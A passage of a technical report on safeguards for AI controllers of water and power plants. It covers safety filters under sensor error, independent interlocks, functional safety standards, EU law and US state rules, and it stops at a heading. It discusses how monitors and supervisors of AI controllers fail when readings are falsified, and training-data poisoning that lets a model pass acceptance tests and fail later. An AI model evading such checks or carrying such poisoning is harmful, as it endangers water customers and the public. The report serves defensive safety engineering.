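The filter would now let the level rise to 3.4 metres, but the top of the wall is at 3.2 metres. The table shows a case in which an AI system keeps commanding full speed.

| Minutes after the true level passes 3.0 m | True level (m) | Reading (m) | Rise the filter allows (m per hour) |
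|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| 17 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| 42 | 3.2, the tank overflows | 2.8 | 0.2 |

Once the tank overflows, the level stops rising and the reading stays at 2.8 metres. The filter therefore still calculates that the tank is safe and keeps allowing a rise of 0.2 metres an hour, which sends 20 cubic metres an hour over the wall until someone notices.

A float switch mounted at 3.1 metres and wired into the pump's power supply would stop the pump after 17 minutes. That is 25 minutes before the overflow, with room left for another 10 cubic metres of water. The switch doesn't use the level sensor, so the size of the sensor's error doesn't affect it.

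### Allowing for sensor error

Most work on control barrier functions assumes that the controller knows the plant's true condition, according to van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*. Several groups have recently designed filters that allow for a limited error. The simplest version for the tank subtracts an error margin from the limit, so that

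rate of rise ≤ 3.0 − margin − reading

| Margin (m) | Highest level with a correct sensor (m) | Level the filter permits with a sensor 0.4 m low (m) | Storage given up (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.4, overflows | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 3.3, overflows | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 40 |

Full protection against an error of 0.4 metres leaves 40 cubic metres, or 13% of the usable storage, unused on every day that the sensor works. It also covers errors only up to the size the designers assumed. If the sensor reads 0.7 metres low, the filter in the last row allows a level of 3.3 metres and the tank overflows again.

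The middle row resembles a result in *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025). The paper's filter adds a safety term to the barrier condition. It keeps the plant within the original limit when the error is small, and within a wider limit when the error is larger. Engineers can build and run the filter without knowing how large the error may be, but they need that figure to calculate the wider limit. They should calculate it to check that the plant can tolerate it. In the tank example, a guarantee that the water will stay below 3.3 metres does not rule out water overflowing a 3.2-metre wall.

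Van Wijk and colleagues use a filter that predicts where a backup controller would take the plant and allows a command only if a band of uncertainty around that prediction stays within safe limits. The band narrows as measurements accumulate, so the filter becomes less restrictive. The proof assumes that measurement noise never exceeds a known size and that the model of the plant is exact. They tested the method in simulation.

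*A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties* (2026) takes a stricter approach, requiring each command to be safe for every condition the plant could be in, given the possible error. It lists worn sensors and poor calibration among the causes of this error.

*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compares several of these filters and introduces two more. A simulated drone had to fly past an obstacle using a false estimate of its own position and motion. The table shows results at the larger of the two error levels reported for the drone, with 1,000 flights per filter.

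| Filter | Unsafe flights | Flights that ran out of time | Average time to goal (s) | Computing time per step (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no allowance for error | 17.7% | 0% | 4.50 | 0.47 |
| Nanayakkara and colleagues, weaker setting | 15.5% | 0% | 4.51 | 0.51 |
| Nanayakkara and colleagues, stronger setting | 3.8% | 0% | 4.54 | 0.59 |
| Safe for every possible condition | 0% | 2.0% | 4.68 | 45.28 |
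| New, calculated margin | 0% | 0% | 4.58 | 2.27 |
| New, learned margin | 0% | 0% | 4.56 | 0.57 |

The new filters prevented every collision and made the flights less than 2% longer. The loss of performance was much smaller than in the tank because a drone can steer around an obstacle, while a tank with an uncertain level can only hold less water. The fourth filter sometimes got stuck because no single direction was safe for every position the drone might have been in.

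Rober and colleagues also tried the learned margin on a four-legged robot whose position estimate drifted by up to 18% of the distance travelled. They added a false offset of 15 centimetres. The robot avoided the obstacles in all ten trials, compared with seven out of ten for the standard filter. But the learned margin has no formal guarantee, and the researchers knew the sizes of the drift and the offset and had set the filter's error limit to cover them. A utility with a slowly failing sensor wouldn't know the size of the error, and an intruder could inject an error larger than the limit.

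None of these tests involved a waterworks, but *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (2025) covers water supply. Its method limits the safety risk a learned pump controller may take, relative to the risk under a traditional controller that keeps the tank near a safe level. The risk depends on the water level, so this safeguard also needs an accurate water-level reading.

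### What software does better than a float switch

The best argument for software is that it can act before anything has gone badly wrong. The filter starts slowing the pump at 2.6 metres, while the float switch cuts the power at 3.1 metres. A sudden stop can disturb the rest of the plant, and somebody has to find the cause before restarting the pump.

Software can also enforce limits that change with conditions. A power line can safely carry more current on a cold, windy day than on a hot, still one, and a safe chlorine feed depends on how much water is flowing. A fixed device has to be set either for the worst case, which wastes capacity most of the time, or for a typical case, which leaves the system underprotected when conditions are worse.

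A filter that prevents most bad commands also reduces how often the interlock has to act, and so how often it fails. Suppose that, without any safeguards, the tank would overflow once a year, with one in five overflows caused by false level readings and the rest by bad commands based on true readings. The filter stops nine out of ten of the bad commands but none of the overflows caused by false readings, which leaves 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 overflows a year. The float switch fails 1 time in 100, whatever the cause, so adding it reduces the rate to 0.0028 a year, compared with 0.01 for the switch without the filter.

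| Safeguards | Overflows per year | About once in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 year |
| Filter only | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Float switch only | 0.01 | 100 years |
| Both | 0.0028 | 360 years |

These figures are illustrative, but the pattern holds for a wide range of values. Even a perfect filter would leave an average of one overflow every five years, because it can't correct the false readings. Software checks are therefore useful alongside the switch but a poor replacement for it.

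### Checking or independence

What a safeguard shares with the controller matters more than whether it is software. Modern safety instrumented systems usually run software too. A safeguard can be independent of the AI model, so that it works even when the model is wrong, but still depend completely on the controller's readings. The table covers only safeguards that an intruder has not altered.

| Safeguard | If the AI model is wrong | If the control reading is false |
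|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detector using the plant's own data | May raise an alarm | May raise an alarm, but can miss slow or consistent errors |
| Two-out-of-three vote | No protection unless it drives a trip | Corrects one false sensor out of three |
| Simplex with the control sensor | Protects | Fails |
| Safety filter with the control sensor | Protects | Fails |
| Safety filter with an error margin | Protects | Protects up to the assumed error |
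| Programmed trip with its own sensor, processor and cut-off | Protects | Protects |
| Float switch in the pump's power supply | Protects | Protects |

Only the last two rows add an independent layer. The others add checks, which reduce the number of dangerous situations but can fail together with the sensor that caused them. In a layer of protection analysis, a filter in the ordinary control system could be credited with at most a tenfold reduction in risk, and with none for a chain of events that starts with its own sensor.

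A filter or a reserve controller would also be independent if it ran on a separate processor with its own level sensor and its own way to cut the pump's power. But the utility would then have bought most of the equipment for a trip, and a fixed limit of 3.1 metres is much easier to test than a filter.

An independent programmed trip needs protection from remote changes by intruders, like those in the 2026 attacks on PLC programs. An independent float switch has no program to change, but it can still stick or, like the switch at Buncefield, be left in a position where it doesn't work.

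## What do functional safety standards say about AI control?

A trip with its own sensor, processor and cut-off still works when the AI model or the control reading is wrong. Engineers wrote this arrangement into functional safety standards long before AI controllers existed. These standards cover active safety systems, which detect dangerous conditions and respond to them. IEC 61508 is the general standard, and IEC 61511 adapts it for process plants. The main guidance on AI is *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report by the international bodies ISO and IEC, known as TR 5469.

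### Equipment, control system and safety functions

IEC 61508 separates a plant's equipment from its control system and its safety functions. The equipment under control is the machinery that could do harm, such as the dosing plant's chlorine tank, pump and pipes. The control system uses signals from the process and from operators to run the equipment as intended. A safety function brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, to guard against a particular hazardous event.

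Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, stresses that the equipment under control does not include the safety systems. Engineers add those later, in this order:

1. Define the equipment and its control system.
2. Estimate the risk from the two together, without any safety functions.
3. Compare that risk with what the plant accepts.
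4. Assign the necessary reduction to safety functions and other measures, and give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL).

Without safeguards, control faults in the dosing plant would cause 0.1 overdoses a year. The utility tolerates 0.001 a year, so the safeguards have to reduce the risk by a factor of 100. If the utility tolerated 0.1 a year, the work would end at step 3 and the plant would have no safety function.

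An AI system that sets the pump speed is part of the control system. Replacing a PLC program with a learned model therefore changes the risk in step 2, which should be estimated again.

Lundteigen counts control functions as part of functional safety when safety depends on them working continuously, as in many railway signalling systems. By that criterion, an AI controller would count if a dosing plant had no trip and relied on the controller to prevent overdoses.

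For functions that work continuously or have to act at least once a year, IEC 61508 limits dangerous failures per hour instead of the probability of failure on demand. The SIL 1 band runs from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ and the SIL 2 band from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶. To stay within 0.001 overdoses a year, the unguarded AI controller could have at most 0.001 ÷ 8,760 = 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, which is in the SIL 2 band. Proving this with 95% confidence from operating experience alone would take about 3,000 years without a dangerous failure. Combining the experience of K-water's 44 AI plants would still take about 68 years, even if the plants were identical.

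### AI in safety software

According to Lundteigen, the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not permit AI. The argument rests on four properties that the standard expects of safety software:

- **Correct specification.** Engineers can specify a chlorine trip in one sentence. A trained model's specification is implicit in its training data.
- **Freedom from design faults.** Reviewers can't check a trained model in the way they check ordinary code.
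- **Simplicity.** The software has to be understandable enough for engineers to verify it fully.
- **Predictability.** The function has to behave as specified every time, but a model may get worse over time or may have learned from incomplete data.

Restrictions on conventional safety software show how far a neural network is from meeting these expectations. For example, Lundteigen cites the manual for a safety controller from the engineering company ABB, which does not allow loops in safety programs written in one of the controller's languages.

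TR 5469 describes the ban more narrowly, stating that mature functional safety standards do not yet cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. Its annex also lists an entry in the 2010 edition on using AI to correct faults, which the IEC is reviewing.

Engineers once raised similar objections to PLCs. Before the 1980s, safety logic ran on relays, and many specialists thought software was too opaque, too easy to change and too likely to contain hidden faults. The first edition of IEC 61508 appeared in 1998, and programmable safety systems are now normal. Better methods for specifying and reviewing programs answered much of the concern. AI might gain acceptance as PLCs did, but those methods work poorly on a model whose behaviour comes from data.

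### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) reprinted unaltered, covers AI inside safety functions, AI used to develop them, and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. It sorts each use of AI by its role (the usage level) and by how well engineers can assure the technology (the class).

The examples in the last column are illustrative.

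| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in a water plant |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make the system's decisions automatically | A model that decides when to cut the chlorine pump's power |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but cannot make those decisions | A model that checks the trip's probe for faults |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | A coding tool that writes the trip's program |
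| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decision-making by the function | A tool that helps design a display for operators |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A controller that changes how often the trip has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of sufficient segregation and behaviour control | A planning model with no connection to the plant |

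Class I covers technology that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. A simple linear rule with a few understandable numbers can qualify, even if a machine-learning program found the numbers. In class II, existing standards cover only part of the development and review, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk enough. In class III, engineers can't identify such methods. According to TR 5469, deep-learning models will probably fall into class II or III, while the ordinary software libraries that run them may be class I.

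The simple controller built from poisoned records shows a limit of class I. The controller was a single number that anyone could read, but checking it against those records would not have revealed a problem.

The level and class together determine which methods apply:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No sufficient method known in 2024 |
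| D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

At levels A1 to C, the model may learn only during development. At level D, it may also keep learning while it runs. A class III model has no known route to acceptance at level C, but at level D its class makes no difference. The boundary between C and D therefore matters a great deal to a utility with a deep-learning controller.

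Deciding between classes II and III requires judgement, because it depends on whether the additional methods are good enough. A supplier has an interest in choosing class II.

### Three designs for the dosing plant

TR 5469 does not classify particular waterworks designs, but its definitions lead to the following levels.

| Design | Likely level | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| AI as the interlock | A1 | The model itself needs safety-grade evidence |
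| AI as the controller, with a separate non-AI interlock | C, or D if the plant can show that the AI does not affect the interlock | The interlock carries the safety duty |
| AI as the controller, with an interlock that shares its sensor | C, or A2 if the AI's checks justify sharing the sensor | The level does not reveal the shared weakness |

If a model serves as the interlock and decides when to stop the pump, it makes the decisions of a safety function. It would have to be class I or II, with its learning frozen. By Lundteigen's reading, a plant that used it could not comply with the 2010 edition of IEC 61508.

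An AI controller with a separate interlock may be level C, although it looks like level D because the AI has no part in the trip. The example of level C in the Bureau of Indian Standards reprint is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, which almost any AI controller could do.

In the storage tank filled once a night, an AI controller that aimed for a higher water level than the operators did, and was no steadier, raised the demands on the high-level trip from 0.5 to 8.3 a year. At the higher rate, IEC 61508 rates the trip by failures per hour instead of by probability of failure on demand. If the trip develops 0.02 hidden faults a year and staff test it every three months, its probability of failure on demand at 0.5 demands a year is 0.0025, which is in the SIL 2 band. At 8.3 demands a year, the same trip, whose program the AI has not changed, is rated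 on 0.02 ÷ 8,760 = 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ failures an hour, which is only in the SIL 1 band.

TR 5469 requires "sufficient segregation" for level D but sets no measurable threshold. Its example is a sandbox or hypervisor, which keeps programs apart on one computer. Such separation can stop the AI from altering the trip's software, but it doesn't limit how often the AI drives the plant towards the trip.

A utility could make a stronger case for level D by designing the trip for the worst possible controller, one that commands an overdose all year. With such a controller, the overdose rate would approach the rate of dangerous faults in the trip. Keeping overdoses to at most 0.001 a year would therefore require a trip with at most 0.001 such faults a year, one-twentieth of the rate in the tank example. An AI controller without a trip would have to meet the same limit, which is much harder to demonstrate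 for a learned model than for a few relays and a probe, whose failure rates engineers already record.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) applies the scheme to an AI system that helps operators understand how leaking hydrogen is spreading. The designers chose level D because an independent emergency shutdown system, with conventional safety logic, performs the safety function. The shutdown system is a sound choice, but the level is debatable. If operators act on the predictions before the shutdown system has to, the AI changes how often that system is needed (its demand rate), which points to level C.

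**AI as the controller, with a shared sensor.** The level definitions cover the AI's role but not the chlorine probe, so an analyst who looked only at the model could give this design the same level as the one with a separate interlock. In the worked example, however, sharing the control probe with the trip raised the overdose rate from once in 10,000 years to once in 250 years. Applying the IEC 61511 rules on independence would reveal the problem, so a utility needs to apply both documents.

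If the utility defends the shared probe by arguing that the AI would notice a false reading, the trip relies partly on the AI's check. That makes the check a diagnostic function at level A2, and the model requires much more supporting evidence than an ordinary controller would.

### Three architectures

TR 5469 describes three ways to build a safer system around an AI component.

A monitor either switches control to a simpler, non-AI controller, as in the Simplex architecture, or cuts the power. The monitor may also use AI, but its designers then have to consider how independent it is from the main model. Checking each input against a fixed range is unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data. For example, a chlorine reading and a flow reading may both be within range even though the training data never included that combination.

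**Supervised limits.** A supervisor restricts the AI to actions that it calculates to be safe, as a safety filter does.

In a redundant design, several models process the same task, and a voter or another program combines their outputs. To make shared errors less likely, designers can choose from a list of eight ways to vary the design, including using different teams, training data, hardware, types of model or sensors. Three models could differ in most of these ways and still read the same faulty probe. False inputs designed to fool one model also often fool others.

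According to the text, one of these architectures is sufficient, though designers can also combine them. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), an earlier presentation on the draft, reserved redundant models for cases where no suitable backup or limits exist. Preferring a backup or limits makes more sense for waterworks, where a pump's power can usually be cut and engineers can often calculate a safe level or dose.

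### Why a simple limit on the output can fail

TR 5469 gives two reasons why capping the output of an AI-controlled pump can fail as a safety measure. A tight cap can leave the AI doing little more than following the cap, which removes the benefit of using AI. And in a dynamic system, the danger depends on a condition that builds up over time and does not respond immediately to the controller.

The 100-square-metre tank from the discussion of software checks illustrates both. Its wall is 3.2 metres high. Suppose its pump can deliver 60 cubic metres an hour, and customers draw 20 an hour at night and 50 during the day. The table assumes that the tank starts with 2.0 metres of water and that the AI always runs the pump at the cap.

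| Cap on the pump (m³ per hour) | If customers draw 20 m³ per hour | If customers draw 50 m³ per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Overflows in 3 hours | Overflows in 12 hours |
| 40 | Overflows in 6 hours | Empties in 20 hours |
| 20 | Level stays at 2.0 m | Empties in under 7 hours |

The lowest cap prevents an overflow but can't keep up with daytime demand. The same pump speed is safe at 2.0 metres and dangerous at 3.1, so the limit has to depend on the level.

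The supervisor also has to act early enough. Suppose the only way to stop the inflow is a valve that takes 15 minutes to close at a steady rate. If the pump is at full speed at night, the level is rising by 0.4 metres an hour when the valve starts to close. It will rise about another 0.03 metres before the inflow drops below the 20 cubic metres an hour that customers draw. A supervisor that waited until the level reached 3.2 metres would detect the problem but still let the tank overflow. For this reason, TR 5469 says the switch to a backup should happen while the plant can still reach a safe state.

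For such systems, it points to control barrier functions, which need an accurate level reading. A fixed cap on the pump works without that reading, so it can serve as an extra limit on how fast the danger builds up.

### False data in TR 5469

TR 5469 recognises both run-time falsification and training-data poisoning. It warns that deliberately misleading inputs can affect a model even when it runs on site with sensors connected directly to it. TR 5469 says designers should assess how an attack would affect safety, and who the attackers and victims might be, before choosing countermeasures. It allows them to omit protection in some cases where the attackers are the only possible victims. A waterworks can't use that exemption, because its customers would be among the victims.

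The general advice is to have a supervision function take over when it detects a safety problem, but it may miss the problem if it relies on the probe whose readings were falsified.

The advice on training data includes recording where the data came from, who can access it and how good it is. Using outside computing services requires particular care, because an attacker could prepare data that makes a model pass the buyer's tests and fail later. Briefly retraining the model on a protected local copy of the data can help.

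An ordinary repair can also cause a model to make errors. TR 5469 gives the example of a replacement sensor with a different bias voltage, which shifts the readings away from those in the training data. A utility that changes its chlorine probes should therefore retest any model that uses their readings, even if the new probes are accurate.

TR 5469 leaves the control of malicious action to security standards. It also notes that measures against malicious inputs can conflict with safety properties. For example, a security check that blocks suspicious messages might delay a genuine stop command.

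### The third edition and the planned requirements

The final vote on Part 1 of the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC's catalogue entry, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), still lists it as in development. Voting closed the same day on Part 2, which covers hardware and complete safety systems. IEC lists new requirements on common-cause failures among the changes to Part 2. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the new edition.

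The new edition mentions AI but leaves most of the detail to other documents. The draft scope of Part 1, which the British standards body BSI published in *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, uses the classes from TR 5469. It applies to class I software, and to class II software in combination with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not list class III software as covered, but engineers can apply safety integrity levels to the hardware that runs it.

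Part 3 covers software, so it matters most here, but the scope in its draft is unclear. The version on BSI's site says the part applies to class I, then lists classes II and III without a verb. That could mean that the part also covers classes II and III, or that the drafters left out the words excluding them.

TS 22440 is a planned technical specification in three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. Unlike a technical report, a technical specification can set requirements that a plant or supplier can claim to meet. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists the same three subjects that TR 5469 covers, including non-AI safety functions that guard AI systems. TS 22440 is meant to be used alongside existing functional safety standards. The proposal on BSI's site adds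 general considerations on how security threats can affect an AI system's safety.

The examples part of TS 22440 was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to its ISO/IEC project entry. In July, Lundteigen described the work to turn TR 5469 into a formal standard as in progress, and no part of TS 22440 appears to have been published since. If the new IEC 61508 is published first, its route for class II software will depend on requirements that are not yet final.

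### Where the obligation stops

These documents offer a sound pattern for waterworks and grid operators, in which AI controls the equipment and the operator relies on a conventional safety function to prevent harm. A utility can follow this pattern without waiting for TS 22440, because the safety function contains no AI and existing standards already cover it.

But TR 5469 is not binding, and it presents a second safety instrumented system for critical controls only as an example of how to supervise automation. IEC 61508 does contain requirements, but a plant has to meet them only if a law, regulator, contract or company policy requires it. The foreword to IEC's draft of Part 1 (2025) describes IEC publications as recommendations for international use.

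Even a utility that adopts IEC 61508 needs a separate safety function only if its hazard study finds that the equipment and its control system carry more risk than the utility accepts. An AI supplier can't easily show that the risk is acceptable by promising a nearly perfect model, because IEC 61511 limits the reliability that analysts may assume for an ordinary control system. The utility may have more influence over the result when it decides how much risk to tolerate.

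Small reductions in risk can fall outside the standard too. If control faults cause 0.1 overdoses a year and the utility tolerates 0.02, it needs to reduce them only by a factor of 5, which is below SIL 1. The draft of Part 1 excludes an electronic safety system that can achieve such a reduction on its own. The utility could still install a cut-off, but IEC 61508 would not govern its design.

The draft is mainly concerned with failures that could affect people's safety or the environment, and its use is optional for protecting equipment. A chlorine overdose clearly falls within the main concern, but an AI error that damages a transformer might not. A power cut is harder to classify because it may endanger a hospital patient while most customers only lose electricity for an evening. The people who write the grid operator's hazard study have to decide whether to count these indirect effects.

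A utility can use the purchase contract to bind its supplier to the pattern. The contract would have to name each safety function, the device that performs it and the sensor that device uses, and require a new hazard study before the AI takes control. Asking only for "compliance with TR 5469" would achieve little, because TR 5469 sets no requirements.

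## What do governments and utility rules require?

Apart from the functional safety standards, governments and regulators issue three kinds of documents: legally binding rules, conditions of approval and voluntary advice. An authority can penalise a utility that breaks a binding rule. Conditions of approval apply when a utility asks a regulator to accept its plans for a new or altered plant. Utilities can choose whether to follow voluntary advice.

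The most detailed government text on AI in plant control is voluntary. Some US states require interlocks that stop chemical pumps when no water is flowing, but these don't stop a controller from acting on a false reading while water is flowing.

### Voluntary advice from nine agencies

CISA and eight other agencies state in their December 2025 guidance that it imposes no requirements and that anyone who follows it does so voluntarily. Four pieces of advice matter most for an AI system that controls equipment:

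- Limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays.
- Make sure that any AI-run process can return to conventional automation or manual control, and set thresholds for when it should.
- Add the AI system's failure states, including how to bypass or replace it, to the plant's safety and incident-response procedures.
- Where AI changes the control logic itself, use safety thresholds, output from alternative sensors or changes of state to give people a chance to intervene.

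The guidance does not call for a separate physical interlock. The last item comes closest, but a plant could follow it using only a software threshold, and its purpose is to bring in a person, who then has to stop the pump.

Returning to conventional control protects against a bad model but not against a frozen chlorine probe, because the PLC would use the same false reading. The advice on training is more useful here, since it suggests that staff learn to check AI output against other instruments or their own senses. A hand test of the water would expose the frozen probe. In the earlier example, the smaller pump took 12.5 hours to reach its maximum, so a test every shift would probably catch the fault in time, but a daily test might not.

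CISA is firmer about language models, which its guidance says "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology because they can produce plausible but false information. It doesn't rule out other kinds of AI in that role, and its examples of current uses include small predictive models that run on PLCs and help maintain a known safe state. CISA's position is looser than the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which Lundteigen reads as not permitting AI in safety functions.

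The guidance cites IEC 61508 only to define functional safety, and the AI standards it lists are three European documents on security. A utility could follow all of it without coming across the rules on independent protection layers.

A utility can make parts of the advice binding on a vendor by writing them into the purchase contract. CISA recommends that utilities ask vendors to disclose any AI features in their products, report signs that the AI can take inappropriate action, and let the operator switch those features off. A utility could also require a specific interlock in the same contract.

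### When AI counts as a safety component in the EU

The European Union's AI Act is binding law. Apart from a few bans, its strictest requirements apply to AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These include those used as safety components in managing and operating water, gas, heating and electricity supplies.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply this to a utility. A safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks that could injure people or damage property. It may do this in any of six ways:

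1. Detecting dangerous situations.
2. Detecting maintenance needs that would become dangerous if ignored.
3. Preventing harm.
4. Controlling or limiting harm.
5. Reducing the consequences of harm.
6. Controlling or supervising another system that has a safety function.

AI that only informs people, supports them or improves efficiency doesn't qualify. The Commission's examples show roughly where the line falls.

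| AI system | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Yes | It is a safety component |
| Detector of unusual grid data that supports decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes | It monitors critical functions |
| Controller that adjusts traffic lights to live traffic | Yes | It limits possible harm to road users |
| System that warns a grid control centre of likely outages | No | An operator decides, and it is one precaution among several |
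| Demand forecasts used to optimise a grid | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Maintenance predictions for a gas pipeline | No | Existing safety systems still work independently |

It is unclear why the grid detector is high-risk and the outage warning is not, since both inform people who then decide. In the same draft, the Commission writes that human involvement does not affect whether a system falls within a listed use.

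AI in a water or energy supply is high-risk only if a member state has designated the operator as a critical entity under a separate EU directive. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, notes that the same AI system would not be high-risk at a utility without that status. Small waterworks seem the least likely to have it, although they may also have the fewest staff and instruments to catch a wrong chemical dose.

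### An AI controller that is not a safeguard

An AI system that sets the chlorine dose to save chemicals would probably fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. Recital 55, in the Act's explanatory introduction, describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function, and a treatment plant can't function without some control of its dosing. Digital Watch's *The AI Act’s fine line on critical infrastructure* reports that, during drafting, members of the European Parliament worked on a proposal to separate management systems from safety components.

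Process engineers make the same distinction between control and safety as the AI Act, but they use it differently. IEC 61511 requires a plant to add safeguards if its control system leaves too much risk. Under the AI Act, a controller can fall outside the high-risk category because it handles control rather than safety, even if the plant has no safeguards.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, strengthens the case for leaving controllers out. According to its introduction, a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes systems meant solely for automation or better performance.

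The original definition of a safety component also covers any component whose failure endangers people or property, whatever its purpose. The European Commission applies this to products. For example, AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently is a safety component if a fault in it could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. For water and energy supplies, however, the draft accepts only the six protective functions. An efficiency controller could therefore be a safety component in a household boiler but not in a waterworks, where its failure might harm many more people.

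Chlorine is also added to protect health. A supplier who advertises an AI controller as keeping drinking water free of disease has arguably given it a safety function, but one who advertises the same model as saving chemicals may not have. The Commission looks for the intended purpose in the supplier's instructions, technical documents and sales materials, so the wording could affect the result.

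The traffic-light example is the closest to direct actuation, because the AI changes the lights itself. A water supplier could object that the draft requires protection of the infrastructure's physical integrity. This part of the test seems poorly suited to water treatment. An overflowing tank might damage the plant, but a chlorine overdose can make people ill without damaging it.

These arguments leave some doubt, but the draft points more clearly towards excluding a controller that the supplier sells for efficiency.

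The European Commission also tells assessors to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. A utility with an independent chlorine trip would therefore have a better case that its AI is not high-risk, which is a useful incentive to install one. But the owner of an efficiency controller that is already outside the high-risk category gains no legal advantage under the Act from adding a trip.

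The European Commission states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The current draft dates from May 2026, before the Digital Omnibus became law, and uses the older definition. Consultation closed on 23 July. In *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), the compliance company Secure Privacy expected a final version by the end of the year, but none appears to have been published by early December.

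### Data poisoning and the postponed dates

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, suppliers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers training-data poisoning directly and at least part of run-time falsification. An intruder who makes a chlorine probe read 0.3 mg/L too low is a borderline case, because the model responds correctly to the data it receives and an ordinary PLC would also overdose. Article 15 also calls for resilience to faults in the system's surroundings, which should include a dirty probe. It allows backup or fail-safe plans as one way to provide that resilience but doesn't require a separate interlock, even for a high-risk system.

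For critical infrastructure, suppliers assess their own compliance without an outside body. The utility must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A waterworks usually owns its sensors, so it could not leave the quality of their readings entirely to the supplier.

EU duties for high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027. The European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. For AI in regulated products, such as gas appliances, the start date moved by 12 months to 2 August 2028, according to the information site *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

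McCann FitzGerald explains that a high-risk system already in use before December 2027 is exempt from the EU AI Act unless its design changes significantly, though a system used by a public authority must comply by 2 August 2030. A private utility could therefore install an AI interlock in November 2027 and keep it outside the Act for years. How long the exemption lasts may depend on whether regular retraining counts as a significant change, since retraining can alter a model's behaviour without changing any equipment.

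### Chemical feeders and flow

US states regulate the design of waterworks in more detail than the EU's AI Act does. Many draw on the *Recommended Standards for Water Works*, often called the Ten States Standards, which a group of states around the Great Lakes and upper Mississippi wrote with Ontario. *Chemical Feed System Design* (Ludwigson, 2022) lists them among the codes that state agencies commonly adopt. A recommended standard becomes binding if the state puts it into law, or a condition of approval if reviewers apply it to plans.

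The New Mexico Environment Department's *Recommended Standards for Water Facilities* (2006) are guidance for the department's staff, who use them to review and approve plans. A utility that ignores them might break no law but still fail to get its design approved.

Wisconsin, one of the ten states, has binding rules. Its administrative code requires an interlock between each chemical feed pump and the well or service pump that moves the water. Automatic control must be able to return to manual control when necessary. Fluoride feeders need a secondary control, and the state can require one for other chemicals.

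The code also requires feeders to dose in proportion to flow, and where the flow varies, a water meter must control the dosing rate. As a further protection, the Wisconsin Legislature allows but does not require plants to combine automatic feed control with residual analysers that raise an alarm at critical values.

These rules work when the water pump stops, but not when water keeps flowing and the AI raises the chlorine dose to 6 mg/L because its chlorine probe is stuck on one reading.

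| Flow (cubic metres a day) | Chlorine fed at 1 mg/L (kg a day) | Chlorine fed at 6 mg/L (kg a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 60 |

In both columns, the feed doubles when the flow doubles, so the overdose is still proportional to flow. Flow pacing also makes the dose depend on another sensor that can be wrong. If the water meter reads twice the true flow, the plant feeds twice the intended dose.

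New Jersey's binding rule on *Chemical handling and chemical feed systems* addresses pacing and also limits variation in the feed rate to 5% of the intended rate. This limits pump error, but a pump can comply even if the intended rate is wrong. If a false reading leads the AI to set the dose at 3 mg/L, a pump that delivers between 2.85 and 3.15 mg/L is within the limit.

New Hampshire's rule comes closest to covering this fault. It requires two safeguards against overfeeding, but a plant can comply with two devices that don't measure chlorine.

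Federal law adds little protection against a fault like this one because the chlorine limit is an annual average. America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to automated systems, and to review the assessment every five years. The Act does not specify which safeguards they must install.

### Binding rules for the high-voltage grid

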